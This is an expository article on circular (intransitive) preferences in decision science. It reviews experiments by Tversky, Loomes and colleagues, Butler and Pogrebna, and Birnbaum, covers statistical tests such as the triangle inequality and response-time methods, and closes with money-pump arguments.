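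The column of plain sums shows why a straight-line φ cannot produce a cycle. The differences for each feature add up to zero around the circle, as +3, +1 and −4 do for rent, so the three sums must also add up to zero and cannot all be negative. Once the differences are squared, they no longer have to add up to zero. The theorem implies that some possible set of three flats will produce a cycle, not that every set will. If a person's φ is slightly curved, an experimenter who doesn't know its shape could search for a long time before finding such a set.

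People have good reasons to compare options feature by feature. Judging the difference in price between two flats is easier than deciding what each flat is worth as a whole, and people can ignore small differences that cancel out. Tversky thought that the way options are presented would influence whether people compare them this way. In an election, he thought voters would tend to judge each candidate as a whole if the candidates appeared one after another and each went through all the issues, but would tend to compare them issue by issue if a debate took the issues in turn.

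Ranyard and colleagues fitted a simplified version of the model to people's choices in the gamble experiment and its later repetitions. It described most participants well, including many whose majority choices were circular. However, many of the participants with transitive choices seem to have looked at only one feature, always taking the larger prize or always the better chance of winning. Their choices fit a utility function even though they seem not to have weighed the prizes against the chances.

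### Regret

Economists became interested in cycles partly because of a finding psychologists reported in 1971, that people often choose a fairly safe bet over a long shot but then ask a higher price for the long shot. This pattern, called preference reversal, might mean that people think differently when they set prices than when they choose, or that the procedure for eliciting prices misleads them. In *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (1991), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden tested a third explanation, that the preferences themselves are circular.

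They derived the cycle from regret theory, which assumes that people compare what they would get from one option with what they would have got from the other if the same event had happened. Suppose that options A and B pay aⱼ and bⱼ in event j, which has probability pⱼ. A person prefers A to B when

p₁Ψ(a₁, b₁) + p₂Ψ(a₂, b₂) + p₃Ψ(a₃, b₃) > 0.

The number Ψ(a, b) measures how much it matters to get a rather than b. It is positive when a is the larger sum, and Ψ(b, a) = −Ψ(a, b). The theory's distinctive assumption, regret aversion, is that a large difference matters more than the smaller differences that make it up combined. For any sums x > y > z, Ψ(x, z) is greater than Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z). Squared differences have this property, since 5² is greater than 3² + 2².

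One of the ten sets of options in the experiment was this:

| Option | Probability 0.4 | Probability 0.3 | Probability 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (long shot) | £10 | £3 | £3 | £5.80 |
| B (safer bet) | £7.50 | £7.50 | £1 | £5.55 |
| C (sure sum) | £5 | £5 | £5 | £5.00 |

If a person feels differences in proportion to their squares, the totals are

B against A: −0.4 × 2.5² + 0.3 × 4.5² − 0.3 × 2² ≈ +2.4

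C against B: −0.4 × 2.5² − 0.3 × 2.5² + 0.3 × 4² ≈ +0.4

A against C: 0.4 × 5² − 0.3 × 2² − 0.3 × 2² = +7.6.

This person prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. In each comparison, the largest single difference determines the choice. Anyone with this cycle would also show a preference reversal. The long shot must be worth more than £5 to them and the safer bet less than £5, yet they choose the safer bet over the long shot. Regret aversion allows this cycle and any transitive ranking, but in sets like this one it rules out the opposite cycle.

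In the experiment, 200 people chose between pairs of options without stating any prices. Each answered 20 questions, 15 of them about five sets of three options. The experimenters made it easy to be consistent by usually putting the three questions about a set on the same sheet and by letting people look through the whole booklet and change earlier answers before handing it in. Each person then rolled a twenty-sided die to pick the question that counted, and a numbered ticket in a sealed envelope determined the payment.

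In all ten sets, the predicted cycle was more common than the opposite one, and in seven the difference was significant. In the set shown above, 28 of 100 people gave the predicted cycle and one gave the opposite. Across the whole experiment, 98 people cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the other, 11 in both, and 72 not at all.

Of the 1,000 sets of answers, 169 contained the predicted cycle and 35 the opposite one. About 20 per cent were therefore circular, fewer than coin-tossing would produce, so the argument rests on the predicted cycle being much more common than the opposite one. Random errors can also favour one cycle, although Loomes and colleagues thought they should produce both equally often. A person who ranks the options C, B, A needs only one mistake, in the choice between A and C, to produce the predicted cycle, but two to produce the opposite one. This ranking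 was the most common, appearing in 369 of the 1,000 sets of answers.

Slips of this kind still don't explain the whole effect if they are equally likely on every question. To produce 204 cycles, people would have had to slip on almost 29 per cent of the questions. At that rate the predicted cycles could outnumber the others by no more than 2.5 to 1, but the actual ratio was 4.8 to 1. However, people may well slip more often when two options are close in value, which could produce a larger imbalance. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), neither this experiment nor Tversky's is decisive.

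### Options that beat each other in a circle

Regret aversion gives large differences extra weight. At the other extreme, a person may ignore the size of a difference and ask only which option is more likely to come out ahead. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, give the example of a fund manager who will reward a broker for picking the portfolio that does best. The portfolios are independent of each other:

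- A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise.
- B pays $3 million for certain.
- C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise.

A beats B whenever A pays $4 million, which happens two times in three. B beats C whenever C pays $2 million, which also happens two times in three. C beats A if C pays $5 million, or if C pays $2 million and A pays $1 million, so the probability that C beats A is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9. Each portfolio is therefore more likely than not to lose to one of the others, although all three pay $3 million on average. The mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described the paradox in 1959. A broker who wants the reward should have circular preferences, and one who relied on transitivity would choose A over C and win less often.

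Most people have no such bonus to earn and care about how much they win. But Butler and Pogrebna suspected that options of this type might provoke cycles for other reasons. They built ten sets of three options on a similar pattern, with larger prizes and some allowance for people's dislike of risk. For comparison, they added an eleventh set that resembled the bets in older studies of preference reversal. One hundred students at the University of Warwick answered 33 questions about pairs of options twice. Between the two rounds, they ranked the options in each set and did other tasks. Each student later played out one randomly drawn question for money.

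In the ten new sets, 26.5 per cent of the answers were circular, compared with 6 per cent in the comparison set. All 100 students gave at least one circular answer. The proportion hardly changed between the first round (27.1 per cent) and the second (25.8 per cent). In 366 cases, a student answered all three questions about a set the same way in both rounds, and in 117 of these the answers were circular.

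One set stood out, with almost 60 per cent of answers circular in each round and 85 students giving circular answers at least once. The safer bet paid £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise, the sure sum was £10, and the long shot paid £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. If people had fixed rankings and only made slips, at most a quarter of the answers would be circular. Even if they drew a new transitive ranking for every question, cycles in one direction could not exceed 8/27 of answers, or about 30 per cent. Yet 59 students gave the same cycle in the first round and 42 in the second.

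In the cycle that the paradox suggests, a person picks the likelier winner each time, taking the safer bet over the sure sum, the sure sum over the long shot, and the long shot over the safer bet. Most of the students who made circular choices did the opposite in all three comparisons. Over the ten sets, the reverse cycles outnumbered the likelier-winner cycles by 19 to 7. The likelier-winner rule inspired the options, but it does not explain how most people chose between them.

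Loomes and colleagues had predicted cycles in this reverse direction from regret. Their own data had already counted against the likelier-winner rule, because in the set with the sure £5, the only cycle that fitted the rule came from the one person who went against the regret prediction. Regret is a less natural explanation in the Warwick experiment, however, because the lotteries were independent and the display did not line up their prizes event by event. Butler and Pogrebna suggest instead that people look mainly at the size of the prizes when choosing between a long shot and a sure sum, so the £27 attracts them, but mainly at the chances when choosing between the long shot and another bet.

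The rankings support the idea that people's preference between two options depends on what else is available. In the set with the £27 prize, students chose the sure £10 over the long shot in only 71 of 200 direct comparisons. But when they ranked all three options, they put the sure £10 first 97 times. Anyone who ranks it first also ranks it above the long shot, so no fixed mixture of transitive rankings can make it more likely to come first than to beat the long shot. Adding the safer bet seems to have changed students' preferences between the other two options. A utility function that gives each option one number regardless of the alternatives could not describe that change, even if no choices between pairs were circular.

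### Selected people, tailored options and forced answers

None of these experiments measures how common circular preferences are in ordinary life. In the gamble experiment, Tversky dismissed ten of the 18 students who first came because they showed no sign of the pattern he was looking for, and six of the remaining eight were circular. He tested those eight on new choices, so the selection did not bias the test of whether they were circular. His stated aim was to find out whether reliable cycles can be produced and under what conditions. Loomes and colleagues and Butler and Pogrebna did not select people in this way, but they too designed their options to provoke cycles.

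How often people give circular answers depends greatly on the design of the options. Butler and Pogrebna already knew from a small pilot that the set with the £27 prize often produced circular answers, since 19 of 27 people had given them. They then made a version in which the safer bet paid at least £5 instead of £3 and the long shot paid £30 or £3 instead of £27 or £5. The number of circular answers fell from 119 out of 200 to 42. In the 1950s, the economist Andreas Papandreou offered students ordinary bundles of tickets for concerts and ball games, and found that at most about one in eight groups of three conflicted with his test of transitivity.

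People may also choose differently depending on whether an experimenter lists a 60 per cent chance of £8 once or as two entries of 30 per cent each. Butler and Pogrebna, who point out that experimenters have mistaken this effect for intransitivity, therefore displayed every payoff in three separate parts, even a sure sum.

A further limit is that people had to pick one of the two options. In the Warwick experiment a slider started at "No preference", but the students could not leave it there. The sociologist Arnold Rose suspected in 1957 that such rules create cycles. He asked 74 students which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the questions two months later. He found more than 300 circular patterns each time, but over 90 per cent of those from the first round did not recur. The rest involved crimes that the student had placed close together. Rose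 concluded that the students were indifferent and had picked at random.

Random picks between equally good options would produce cycles in both directions, so they do not explain the one-sided results, but a consistent way of breaking ties could. Perhaps the students in the gamble experiment had no preference between neighbouring gambles and chose the larger prize because they had to choose one. If they had been allowed to report indifference, they might have done so for each neighbouring pair from a to e, while preferring e to a.

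People who are indifferent between neighbouring gambles but prefer e to a would not have a utility function in the exact sense. Their indifference requires all five gambles to have the same number, while their preference requires e to have a higher number than a. But the failure would be milder, because they could have a stable scale of values and not notice differences below a certain size. They would then rank gambles consistently whenever the gambles were far enough apart.

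## Telling true cycles from noise and from changes of mind

A student named Jim meets his adviser three times a week, and each time he lets her choose between two places on campus. Over time, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each in 20 of 30 choices. Jim starts to doubt her rationality, but she explains that she always picks the place closer to where she is teaching that day.

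| Day | Places from nearest to farthest | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |

Regenwetter and colleagues use this story to show how a varying preference can look circular. The professor has a transitive ranking every day, but her combined choices violate weak stochastic transitivity. She picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, so the rule requires her to pick A over C at least half the time too, but she does so only a third of the time. Her choices do fit a mixture model (which economists also call a random preference model) with a different transitive ranking for each teaching day.

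### What a changing ranking cannot do

A mixture model still limits what a person can choose. Suppose the professor picks C over A on some day. Her ranking that day cannot have A above B and also B above C, because then A would be above C. So either B is above A or C is above B. Over many days, therefore,

P(C over A) ≤ P(B over A) + P(C over B).

Since the two probabilities for each pair add up to 1, this is the same as

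P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality. For the professor the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she just satisfies it.

Her colleague picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time and A over C 70 per cent of the time. He satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and looks far more consistent than she does. But he picks B over A and C over B only 10 per cent of the time each, so if his ranking were transitive on every occasion, he would pick C over A at most 20 per cent of the time. He picks C over A 30 per cent of the time. His total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, so a teaching timetable that switched him between transitive rankings could not produce his choices.

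With up to five options, some mixture of strict rankings reproduces a person's choice probabilities exactly if and only if those probabilities satisfy all the triangle inequalities (there are 20 for five options). With six or more options, the probabilities must also satisfy further conditions.

Passing or failing the test doesn't settle whether a person has circular preferences. The colleague might have the fixed ranking A, B, C and answer the three questions wrongly 10, 10 and 30 per cent of the time. And a person with real cycles can pass. The imaginary person described earlier, who cycles one way in 66 rounds and the opposite way in 34, gets 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98. The inequality tests the combined claim that a person's ranking is always transitive and that the person never makes mistakes.

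### Tversky's students reconsidered

Tversky had judged the choices of five of his eight students to be significantly circular. In 1985 the psychologists Iverson and Falmagne found a mistake in his test. Under weak stochastic transitivity, the probabilities that best fit a circular record include some of exactly one half, which is the edge of what the rule allows. There, the test statistic does not follow the standard distribution that Tversky used to decide how large a value chance could produce. After correcting for this, Iverson and Falmagne found only one significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues counted over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

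The correction was itself too strict. Using more accurate methods developed since then, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues found in *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) that three of the eight students significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. But the professor violates it too, so those three students' rankings might simply have been changing.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested the triangle inequality on the same data. Six of the eight students violated it, but only one, the third on Tversky's list, did so by clearly more than chance would explain. This student chose gamble d over gamble e all 20 times and a over d 12 times. Anyone who always ranks d above e must rank a above e whenever they rank a above d, so the student should have chosen a over e about 12 times or more. The student did so only 5 times, which gives 0.6 + 1 − 0.25 = 1.35, above the inequality's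 limit of 1.

The first student on the list, whose choices the previous section described, broke six of the 20 inequalities, but never by more than 0.15. Chance alone would produce a departure at least as large about a third of the time (p = 0.34). Another student broke only one inequality but had a lower p-value, 0.20. The number of violations is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

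Tversky had picked the eight from 18 volunteers as likely to have circular preferences, so Regenwetter and colleagues asked whether one violation among 18 people might be a false alarm. They reran the experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois. The students chose among Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars, among five gambles with the same average payout, and among chances to win goods such as sandwiches or film rentals. Each student answered every question 20 times, with other questions in between to make earlier answers hard to remember.

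With Tversky's gambles, four students' choices violated the triangle inequalities, one of them significantly. With the equal-payout gambles, eight students' choices did, again one significantly. With the goods, no violation was significant. Two significant results in 54 tests is about what chance produces at the 5 per cent level. However, both came from the same student, each with a p-value below 0.01, which looks more like one person with unusual preferences than two false alarms.

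The test may have missed other cycles. In a simulation, Regenwetter and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of choice probabilities at random from outside the permitted region, and their test detected 77 per cent of them. But most random sets lie far from anything a transitive person would do. Tversky predicted modest cycles among similar gambles, which are harder to detect with 20 answers per question.

### Many people in one data set

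The same mathematics applies when the rankings come from different people. Regenwetter and colleagues examined 107 data sets that pooled answers across participants, including data from May's marriage-partner study and the regret experiment by Loomes and colleagues. Twelve violated the triangle inequalities, four of them significantly, and chance alone would produce about five significant violations.

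Pooling people's choices can easily make consistent preferences look inconsistent. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 31 people chose once between every pair from 17 snacks. Of the group, 58.1 per cent chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and the same percentage chose Fruit Snacks over Reese's and Reese's over M&M's. One person who chose at these rates over repeated trials would violate weak stochastic transitivity. But a group of people with different, perfectly consistent tastes can produce these rates, because 0.58 + 0.58 − 0.42 is 0.74, which is below the limit of 1 for such a group.

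Milder anomalies have the same explanation. KitKat beat M&M's with 84 per cent and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks with 58 per cent, but KitKat beat Fruit Snacks with only 61 per cent. A single person who chooses more reliably the bigger the difference in utility should have picked KitKat over Fruit Snacks at least 84 per cent of the time. The following group reproduces all three figures without anyone being inconsistent:

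| Ranking | Share of the group |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Among the 680 possible groups of three snacks, 41.8 per cent broke the stricter rule that KitKat broke, and 4 per cent broke weak stochastic transitivity. Differences in taste between people could account for all of these violations. A separate task confirmed that tastes differed. When people compared Fruit Snacks and M&M's with another chocolate bar, ten times each, nine people always ranked Fruit Snacks above the bar and the bar above M&M's, while six always did the reverse.

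Pooled data are equally weak evidence that individuals are transitive. If half of a group cycled in one direction and half in the other, every pooled share would be 50 per cent, which easily satisfies the triangle inequality. Even three shares picked at random would satisfy it two times in three. Loomes and colleagues based their argument on how each person combined three answers, which is lost when the answers are pooled. Regenwetter and colleagues put little weight on the 107 data sets themselves, partly because some experiments let people go back and change their answers.

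### Asking the same question twice

The true-and-error model is the theory behind Birnbaum's practice of asking each question twice. It assumes that a person's true preferences stay the same during a short session, so if the two answers differ, one of them must be an error.

Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, illustrates the method with 100 imaginary people who choose twice between A and B. Of these, 65 choose A both times, 15 choose B both times, 10 switch from A to B and 10 switch from B to A. Let e be the chance of an error. A person switches by making an error on one occasion and none on the other, so

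2e(1 − e) = 0.20,

which gives e ≈ 0.113. People chose A 75 per cent of the time overall. If p is the share who truly prefer A, then

0.75 = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e,

which gives p ≈ 0.82. So about 18 per cent really prefer B, although 25 per cent of the answers were for B. If everyone had preferred A and all the B answers had been slips, only about six people would have chosen B twice, instead of 15.

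The same reasoning applies to cycles. In the earlier example, a person with a fixed ranking who errs on one question in ten has about an 8 per cent chance of giving circular answers once, but less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the same circular answers twice in a session. Cycles that repeat within a session are therefore unlikely to be slips.

Birnbaum applied the model to the four sets of gambles that had produced the most cycles in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, using dollars instead of pounds. He excluded 40 people whose answers were too erratic, leaving 220 students, who each answered the questions twice in each of two blocks. In the first round, 155 of 1,760 sets of three answers were circular, and only 41 of these (26 per cent) recurred in the second round. Students who gave the most common transitive pattern in the first round repeated it 71 per cent of the time. After correction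 for error, true cycles made up about 3 per cent. Birnbaum thinks this may be statistically significant, but that a sceptic could call it too small to build a theory on.

That is far below the rate in the Warwick experiment, where about a quarter of the answers were circular. When Birnbaum fitted the model to the Warwick data, he found small but significant violations in four of the 11 sets. The displays may partly explain the remaining difference. Birnbaum's students saw the prizes of both gambles lined up by the colour of the marble that would decide the outcome, which made the prizes easy to compare case by case. But nobody has shown that this reduced the cycles.

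In a version of the model for single individuals, a person's true preferences can change between sessions, but not within one. Birnbaum had 22 people answer each question about the same four sets 60 times. Most had transitive preferences. One person showed the cycle expected from always picking the option more likely to win, and six others had circular preferences for at least one set at least part of the time. Collecting so many answers from each person can reveal cycles that occur only in some sessions, which a single session with many people cannot do.

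Birnbaum and Lucy Wan went further in 2020 with a model in which the parameters that determine a person's preferences, such as how much the person dislikes risk, drift over time, so today's preferences depend on yesterday's. They noted that older methods can classify the choices of an intransitive process as transitive, and vice versa. The triangle-inequality test can misclassify choices in this way because it treats the 20 answers to a question as independent draws, which they are not if a student keeps one ranking for a whole afternoon.

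A weakness of the true-and-error model is that a change of mind during a session looks like a mistake. Under the model, a mistake that someone makes every time also counts as a true preference, because by "true" Birnbaum means only whatever drives the answers systematically in that setting. In his own data, students offered $8 for certain or a gamble that paid $10, $9 or $8 took the certain $8 a quarter of the time, though the gamble could never pay less. By this standard, most of these choices reflect a true preference for the sure sum. In the study with 22 people, two participants took the worse option in such questions all 60 times, while being almost perfectly consistent and transitive in 720 other choices. Presumably they looked for the safe option and considered nothing else, so transitive choices can evidently come from a very crude rule.

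### Models that predict the cycle

Showing that transitivity is the best explanation requires comparing it with a rival, not just failing to reject it. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober did this in 2014 with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another, with each probability averaged over all possible values of the model's parameters. As Ranyard and colleagues report, Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober compared each transitive model with one that allows any choice probabilities. They found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight students and against the mixture model for three.

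One of these three was the first student on Tversky's list, whose choices had seemed compatible with a mixture of rankings (p = 0.34). Both results can hold because the tests differ. Regenwetter and colleagues found that the single best-fitting mixture could have produced the student's choices. The Bayes factor averages over all mixtures, most of which make those choices very improbable, and on this measure the unrestricted model does about ten times better.

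Ranyard and colleagues then tested models that can produce cycles. Their main one builds on Tversky's idea that people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances. Neighbouring gambles on Tversky's list are one step apart, and a and e are four steps apart. The model says that the probability P of taking the larger prize depends only on the number of steps d:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a₀ + a₁d.

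When the right side is positive, the person usually takes the larger prize, and when it is negative, the better chance. If the sign changes somewhere between one step and four, the person violates weak stochastic transitivity. For the first student the best values are a₀ = 2.52 and a₁ = −0.98, so the change comes between two steps and three. These two numbers describe 200 choices well:

| Steps apart | Larger prize, according to the model | Larger prize, actual choices |
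|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 81% |
| 2 | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 40% | 43% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% |

The rival model has a threshold instead of a straight line. The probability of choosing the larger prize takes one value up to a certain number of steps and another beyond it, so the model includes a noisy version of the lexicographic semiorder. The straight-line model with a cycle best described five of Tversky's eight students, the threshold model with a cycle best described one, and models without cycles best described the other two. So the students seem to have weighed prizes against chances instead of ignoring small differences in the chances.

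Ranyard and colleagues also analysed four replications of the experiment. Including Tversky's students, they had data on 90 people. For 41 of them, a model with a cycle had more support than any transitive model. The fitted preferences of 15 of the 41 satisfied the triangle inequality, so a changing ranking could still explain their choices. A mixture of rankings does not seem to explain the choices of the other 26, who make up 29 per cent of the 90. This percentage is not an estimate for people in general, because 13 of the 90 had passed a screening for circular choices and none of the 26 were among the unscreened students at Illinois.

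Some evidence also suggests that the same people make circular choices on different occasions. In four of the experiments, the researchers used one set of a person's choices to predict whether another set would show a cycle. A model with a cycle fitted best for about two thirds of the 29 people predicted to show one, compared with four or five of the 31 predicted not to, depending on the statistical method. Luck cannot easily explain this difference, but a stable mixture of rankings could, because someone whose ranking varies in the same way in both sets would produce similar totals in both.

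The Bayes factors also penalize the mixture model for its flexibility, since it allows any mixture of the 120 possible rankings of five gambles, while the straight-line model has only two adjustable numbers. A narrower transitive model, such as one that lets people's attitude to risk vary within limits, might do better.

### Fast cycles

All these methods use only what people chose. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) also uses how long they took to choose. Psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that people make more errors when two options are hard to tell apart, and have long known that such choices also take longer. Errors should therefore tend to be slow. If errors produced a cycle, at least one of its choices should be slow, so a cycle made up entirely of fast choices is hard to dismiss as noise.

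In a first rough check, the researchers called a choice fast if the person's average time for it was below that person's median time. They used two earlier experiments with gambles that paid a prize or nothing. Davis-Stober and colleagues had 60 people make 960 choices each, and Kalenscher and colleagues had 30 people make each of ten choices 20 times in a brain scanner. In the first experiment, 54 per cent of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity consisted only of fast choices, and in the second, 90 per cent did.

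Their full method sets a stricter condition. Suppose that a person chooses x over y on a share p of occasions, and let F(t) be the fraction of those choices that took t seconds or less. Let q and G(t) be the corresponding figures for the choices of y. The data reveal a preference for x if

p × F(t) ≥ q × G(t) at every t,

and the preference is strict if the left side is larger for some t. In words, whatever time limit one sets, the person must have chosen x within the limit at least as often as y. Suppose that someone picks x 12 times and y 8 times. If one second is enough for four of the y choices but only three of the x choices, the condition fails and the preference remains unknown, despite the majority for x.

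Two people from the scanner experiment show how this works. They chose among these gambles:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | 29% |
| 2 | $475 | 32% |
| 3 | $450 | 35% |
| 4 | $425 | 38% |
| 5 | $400 | 41% |

Subject 26 chose gamble 1 over 2 in 55 per cent of cases, 2 over 3 in 80 per cent and 3 over 1 in 60 per cent. Subject 27 chose 5 over 4 in 65 per cent, 4 over 3 in 90 per cent and 3 over 5 in 60 per cent. Each person's majority choices form a cycle. For subject 26, the condition holds for the first two pairs but fails for gambles 3 and 1, because at some time limits the choices of 1 outnumber those of 3, so the cycle might be noise. For subject 27, the condition holds for all three pairs, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count the cycle as a revealed violation of transitivity. The triangle inequality, which sets a limit of 1, separates the two people in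 the same way. Subject 26 is within the limit at 0.55 + 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.95, and subject 27 exceeds it at 0.65 + 0.90 − 0.40 = 1.15.

The method often gives no answer. It revealed a preference in 57 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 77 per cent in the second. A loop of gambles can be classed as circular or transitive only if the method reveals a preference for every pair in it, which happened for 21 per cent of loops in the first experiment and 54 per cent in the second. For the average person, 19 per cent of these loops were circular in the first experiment and 14 per cent in the second, but individuals ranged from 2 to 40 per cent in the first and from 0 to 50 per cent in the second. Time pressure doesn't seem to be responsible, because people usually answered within about two seconds, well under the four-second limit, and the sessions without a limit gave similar results.

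The method also seems to identify different cycles from the straight-line model. Subject 27 preferred the better chance between neighbouring gambles and the larger prize between gambles two steps apart, the reverse of Tversky's students. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give this direction as an example of the cycles they found most often. Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed data that included the same scanner experiment, but all the cycles they fitted ran in Tversky's direction.

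### Whether the timing evidence excludes every transitive model

In a 2024 working paper, first circulated in 2022, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues claim that no model with transitive preferences can explain a revealed cycle, whatever the noise and even if the preferences change. Their theorem assumes that a person leans towards one of the two options with a strength that varies from moment to moment. The noise must be unbiased, so that these leanings average out to the person's underlying preference. The leanings must also cover a continuous range, and a stronger leaning must always produce a faster answer.

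Under these assumptions, the theorem handles many changing preferences correctly. Suppose the professor values the nearest place at 2, the middle one at 1 and the farthest at 0. On Mondays and Fridays she prefers A to B by 1 point, and on Wednesdays she prefers B to A by 2, so her average leaning between A and B is zero. She feels most strongly on Wednesdays and answers fastest then, so at short time limits she chooses B more often than A. The condition therefore fails, and the method correctly reveals no cycle. The same holds for any mixture in which the leanings are differences between utilities. Those differences add up to zero around a circle, as they did for the three flats, so a person cannot lean on average toward the next option at every step.

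But suppose the professor looks up which place is nearer and takes equally long whatever the answer. Then F(t) and G(t) are equal, and the condition for A over B becomes 2/3 × F(t) ≥ 1/3 × F(t), which is true at every time limit. The same goes for B over C and for C over A. The method would therefore report a genuine cycle even though the professor's preferences are transitive on each day.

The theorem's conclusion about her is correct. It defines the strength of a transitive preference as the difference between two utilities, and no set of such strengths fits her response times. Transitivity alone requires only a ranking. A ranking doesn't specify how far apart the options are, so it doesn't imply that people decide faster when the gap is large. A revealed cycle therefore excludes every transitive model in which response speed reflects a gap in utility. That is still a large class, and the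 link between close choices and slow answers is well established. Whether that link holds for people whose rankings change from day to day is a separate question.

The timing method also depends on the assumption that noise is unbiased. The car buyer who treats $47 as nothing errs in the same direction every time, and probably quickly, so by this method he prefers the car with the radio. Someone who thinks he overlooked a real cost would call his choice a mistake, and response times can't show whether it is a mistake or a preference.

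A more practical difficulty is that experiments collect too few observations. The theorem concerns a person's true choice probabilities and response times, but an experiment can only estimate them. Subject 27 chose gamble 3 over gamble 5 about 12 times out of 20, and a fair coin would favour gamble 3 at least that often in a quarter of such experiments. Chance also produces many cycles. If coin tosses decided every pair, a quarter of the loops of three gambles and an eighth of the loops of four would be circular, not far from the 19 and 14 per cent that the researchers found. Asking each question hundreds of times would reduce the role of chance, but it would also give people more time to change their minds.

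## Whether circular preferences cost money and are irrational

A genuine preference cycle does not necessarily harm the person who has it. The standard argument that it could uses a story about a university job. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) credit the story to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Mr. S. can be a full professor on $5,000 a year, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the higher rank matters more to him than the extra $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 matters more to him than the difference in rank.

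Suppose Mr. S. has the assistant professorship. The head of department, who knows his preferences, offers him a post he prefers in return for a small bribe, and then makes another such offer.

| Trade | Gives up | Gets | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | assistant | associate | $25 |
| 2 | associate | full | $50 |
| 3 | full | assistant | $75 |

The original story ends as the head proposes the third trade. If Mr. S. pays the same price for that trade, he ends up with the post he started with and $75 less, and the head can start again. A cycle of trades like this is called a money pump.

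The pump works only if Mr. S. will pay for every swap he prefers. This is a mild assumption, because if he prefers one post to another at all, there should be some sum small enough that he would pay it to switch. He must also treat each offer as the only one, without remembering where he started or considering what comes next. His preferences must also stay the same while he trades. After 20 rounds he would be $1,500 poorer and might care more about salary than rank, which would end the cycle.

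Without that last assumption, a loss proves little. Suppose someone in the assistant post most wants the associate post in January, the full professorship in February and the assistant post in March. If she pays $25 for each move, she also ends up back where she began, with $75 less. But she had a utility function each month, and each payment got her what she most wanted at the time.

### Seeing the trades coming

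The obvious objection is that a sensible person would foresee the loss and avoid it. Suppose Mr. S. knows all three offers in advance, and that the head will stop as soon as he refuses one. He can reason backwards. If he held the full professorship, he would accept the third trade and end up as an assistant professor, $75 poorer. Accepting the second trade would therefore lead back to the assistant post, and he would rather stay an associate professor. So he accepts the first trade and refuses the second, which means he has paid $25 for a post he prefers and has not been exploited.

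The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz replied by making the dealer more persistent. Suppose the head makes three offers whatever happens, each time proposing the next post in the circle for $25. The result then depends only on how many offers Mr. S. accepts:

| Offers accepted | Final post | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | assistant | $0 |
| 1 | associate | $25 |
| 2 | full | $50 |
| 3 | assistant | $75 |

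He will accept the last offer whatever he did earlier, because he always prefers the next post to the one he holds. So if he accepted the first offer, accepting the second means three acceptances in total, which gives him the assistant post, and refusing it means two, which gives him the full professorship. He prefers the assistant post, so he accepts. If he refused the first offer, accepting the second means two acceptances and the full professorship, and refusing it means one and the associate post. He prefers full to associate, so he accepts again. Accepting the first offer therefore also leads to three acceptances and refusing it to two, so he accepts that offer as well. He ends up paying $75 for the post he already had, although he foresaw every step.

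Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, finds a weak point in this version. Mr. S. has to predict what he would do after refusing the first offer, but by his own reasoning, refusing would be a mistake. If he had just made that mistake, he might have no reason to trust his later judgment. And if he expects to keep making mistakes, refusing might be the better choice.

Gustafsson therefore relies on another arrangement, the upfront money pump, in which the head makes up to three offers:

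1. Mr. S. can pay $25 to keep the assistant post, and the dealing ends.
2. If he refuses, he can swap the assistant post for the full professorship, free of charge.
3. If he refuses that too, he can swap the assistant post for the associate one, free of charge.

He could keep his post for nothing by refusing all three offers. But he knows that he would accept the third, since he prefers associate to assistant. The second offer is therefore a choice between full and associate, and he would take full. The first is then a choice between staying an assistant professor with $25 less and becoming a full professor for free. He prefers the assistant post even after paying, so he gives the head $25. Because the payment ends the offers, he never has to trust himself after a mistake. Gustafsson shows that with enough further offers of this kind, the person can end up paying more than a million dollars,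 provided his preferences would survive small changes in the sums.

### What the strongest pump assumes

The upfront pump relies on the assumption that the rational choice depends only on the options still open. Defenders of resolute choice deny this. They would tell Mr. S. to decide at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to that plan. This would save him $25, but at the third offer he would have to turn down a post he prefers to his own, even though accepting it could no longer harm him. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice as a way to escape the pump.

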